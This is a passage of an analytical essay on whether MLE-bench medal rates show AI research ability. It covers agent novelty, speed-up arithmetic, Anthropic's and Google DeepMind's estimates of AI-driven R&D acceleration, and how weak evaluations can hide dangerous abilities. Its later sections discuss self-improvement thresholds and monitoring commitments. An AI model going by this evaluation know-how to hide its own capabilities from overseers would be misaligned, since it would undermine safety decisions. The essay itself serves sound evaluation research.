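This is fairly direct evidence against inferring research ability from medals, since a model with a very high medal rate failed at choosing what to pursue and when to give up. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also had no baseline from researchers new to the topic. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a capable newcomer might also have had a paper rejected after six days. Chan and colleagues' prediction was also more modest, since an agent could carry out many open-ended tasks and still be unable to produce a publishable paper.

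### New ideas and useful ones

A medal doesn't require a new idea, because a contestant can win by applying known methods well. Bhushan and colleagues measured novelty separately from score on ten MLE-bench contests. For each working program an agent wrote, they searched the public notebooks for the most similar human solutions. GPT-5 then rated how different the agent's approach was from those solutions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans, but scored lower in the contests.

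The measure of usefulness resembles Tam and colleagues' gold-normalised score, but uses the best human score in place of the gold threshold. As a run went on, agents' scores improved and their new programs differed less and less from their earlier ones. Human contestants showed the same pattern.

The comparison with medallists probably exaggerates the agents' originality. The human notebooks were written after the contests, when their authors already knew what worked and had little reason to try anything unusual. GPT-5, which did the rating, was also one of the models tested. Bhushan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings and those of human annotators, but the annotators had rated how much a program differed from earlier ones in the same run, not from the human notebooks.

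The finding is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents had promising ideas but failed to turn them into results. It also means that a rising medal rate could come from agents becoming more conventional.

### From faster work to faster progress

Even an excellent research assistant may speed up a company's progress only a little. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

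1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If contest-style engineering takes 30% of a researcher's time and an agent does it ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.37 times as fast. Even if the agent did it instantly, the whole job would go only 1.43 times as fast.

Anthropic's figures differ widely depending on what they measure. The amount of code per engineer comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the test in which models try to make training code run faster from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. METR collected the other two for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports:

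| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code after a model has worked on it | 3 times the original in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| Productivity with AI, as staff rated it in October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier amount |
| Growth of a capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

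The training-code test is the most like a contest because it has one task and one number to improve. It also shows by far the largest change. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and METR regarded the staff ratings as very weak evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what such a rating would imply if taken literally. If an earlier claim of a fourfold gain were true, the company would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain across all activities would be three times as extreme. But if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the formula gives a 1.85-fold gain overall,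 close to the change in the index.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain of that figure, and is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. If that means 80% of the increase in speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

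The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so METR's result is about progress on well-specified problems and may overstate progress in general. Outsiders also have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster.

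McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of the speed-up comes from people using AI as an assistant. So AI can speed up progress before it can do research independently, and a benchmark of autonomous work doesn't measure this help.

### Google DeepMind's result

Google's models also did well on MLE-bench before its researchers saw a clear speed-up in AI research. In January 2026, an agent built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro Preview won medals in 61.3% of the benchmark's contests. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although parts of the work were becoming automated.

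According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. People remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

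An index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference isn't statistically significant. With about half a year of data, Google DeepMind could easily have missed a modest acceleration, so the two companies' results may differ less than "no significant speed-up" and "twice as fast" suggest.

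At about the same time, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. This is compatible with the report, because Gemini can help build the next Gemini without yet making it arrive noticeably sooner.

### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A low score can be useful for ruling out research ability even if a high score proves little. The evaluator needs to know only that a system with research ability would seldom score badly. Concluding from a high score that a system has the ability requires knowing that a system without it would seldom score well, which is much harder to establish for Kaggle contests.

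Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a new system can do a research engineer's whole job, and count a medal rate above 50% as a high score. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Situation | Able systems that score high | Unable systems that score high | Chance of ability after a high score | Chance of ability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
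| Contaminated contests | 98% | 70% | 26% | 1.6% |
| Time limit too short | 70% | 20% | 47% | 8.6% |

In the fair comparison, a high score raises the chance of research ability from 20% to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 32%, which is still well below even odds. A low score reduces it to about 2%.

Contamination makes the high score less convincing and the low score more so, because an agent that fails despite having seen the answers is probably weak. A short time limit has the opposite effect. The other faults in human baselines fall into the same pattern:

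| Fault | Agent's standing looks | Evidence from a low score | Evidence from a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has seen solutions or leaked labels | too high | stronger | weaker |
| Agent has newer methods than the contestants | too high | stronger | weaker |
| Many token entries on the leaderboard | too high | stronger | weaker |
| Evaluator keeps the agent's best run | too high | stronger | weaker |
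| One day, one GPU and no score feedback | too low | weaker | stronger |
| Poor scaffold | too low | weaker | stronger |
| Contestants had AI help | too low | weaker | stronger |
| Best human attempt against the agent's average | too low | weaker | stronger |
| Small rebuilt test set | too high or too low | weaker | weaker |

For a safety decision, faults that make an agent look too weak are usually more dangerous than faults that make it look too strong, because they can lead a company to miss an ability. o1-preview's low medal rate in 2024 was fairly reassuring, even though a better scaffold or more attempts could raise it. PRAXIST's much higher rate isn't similarly reassuring, but the rejected papers show why it doesn't establish research ability either.

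### What replaced the scores in safety decisions

OpenAI left PaperBench out of its self-improvement tests from March 2026, and Anthropic has also found task scores to be of limited use. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* describes an Anthropic system card in which models scored near the maximum on all the tests of AI research ability, so those tests can no longer rule anything out. The card also reported a staff survey in which heavy users put their median productivity gain at 2x.

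METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR thought the report's conclusion on automated research lacked adequate support. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the detail and framing of its questions, and said earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it, which the report's argument did not account for.

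Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds is now the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A medal rate can't show whether a company has reached this threshold, because the threshold depends on how fast the company's models are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI.

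In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet reached a twofold speed-up. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. METR later examined the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the twofold threshold, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

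Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models evaluators can see. The Claude Haiku 5.5 system card had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outside researchers who run MLE-bench on public models would have missed them.

Google DeepMind's October report includes a new overall assessment of how far AI has automated the company's research, combining test results with data on how its staff work. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that AI companies are generally moving from individual tests to this kind of broad judgement, and warns that it works only if a company has a strong safety culture. A medal rate is a much narrower measure, but an outsider can check it by rerunning the benchmark.
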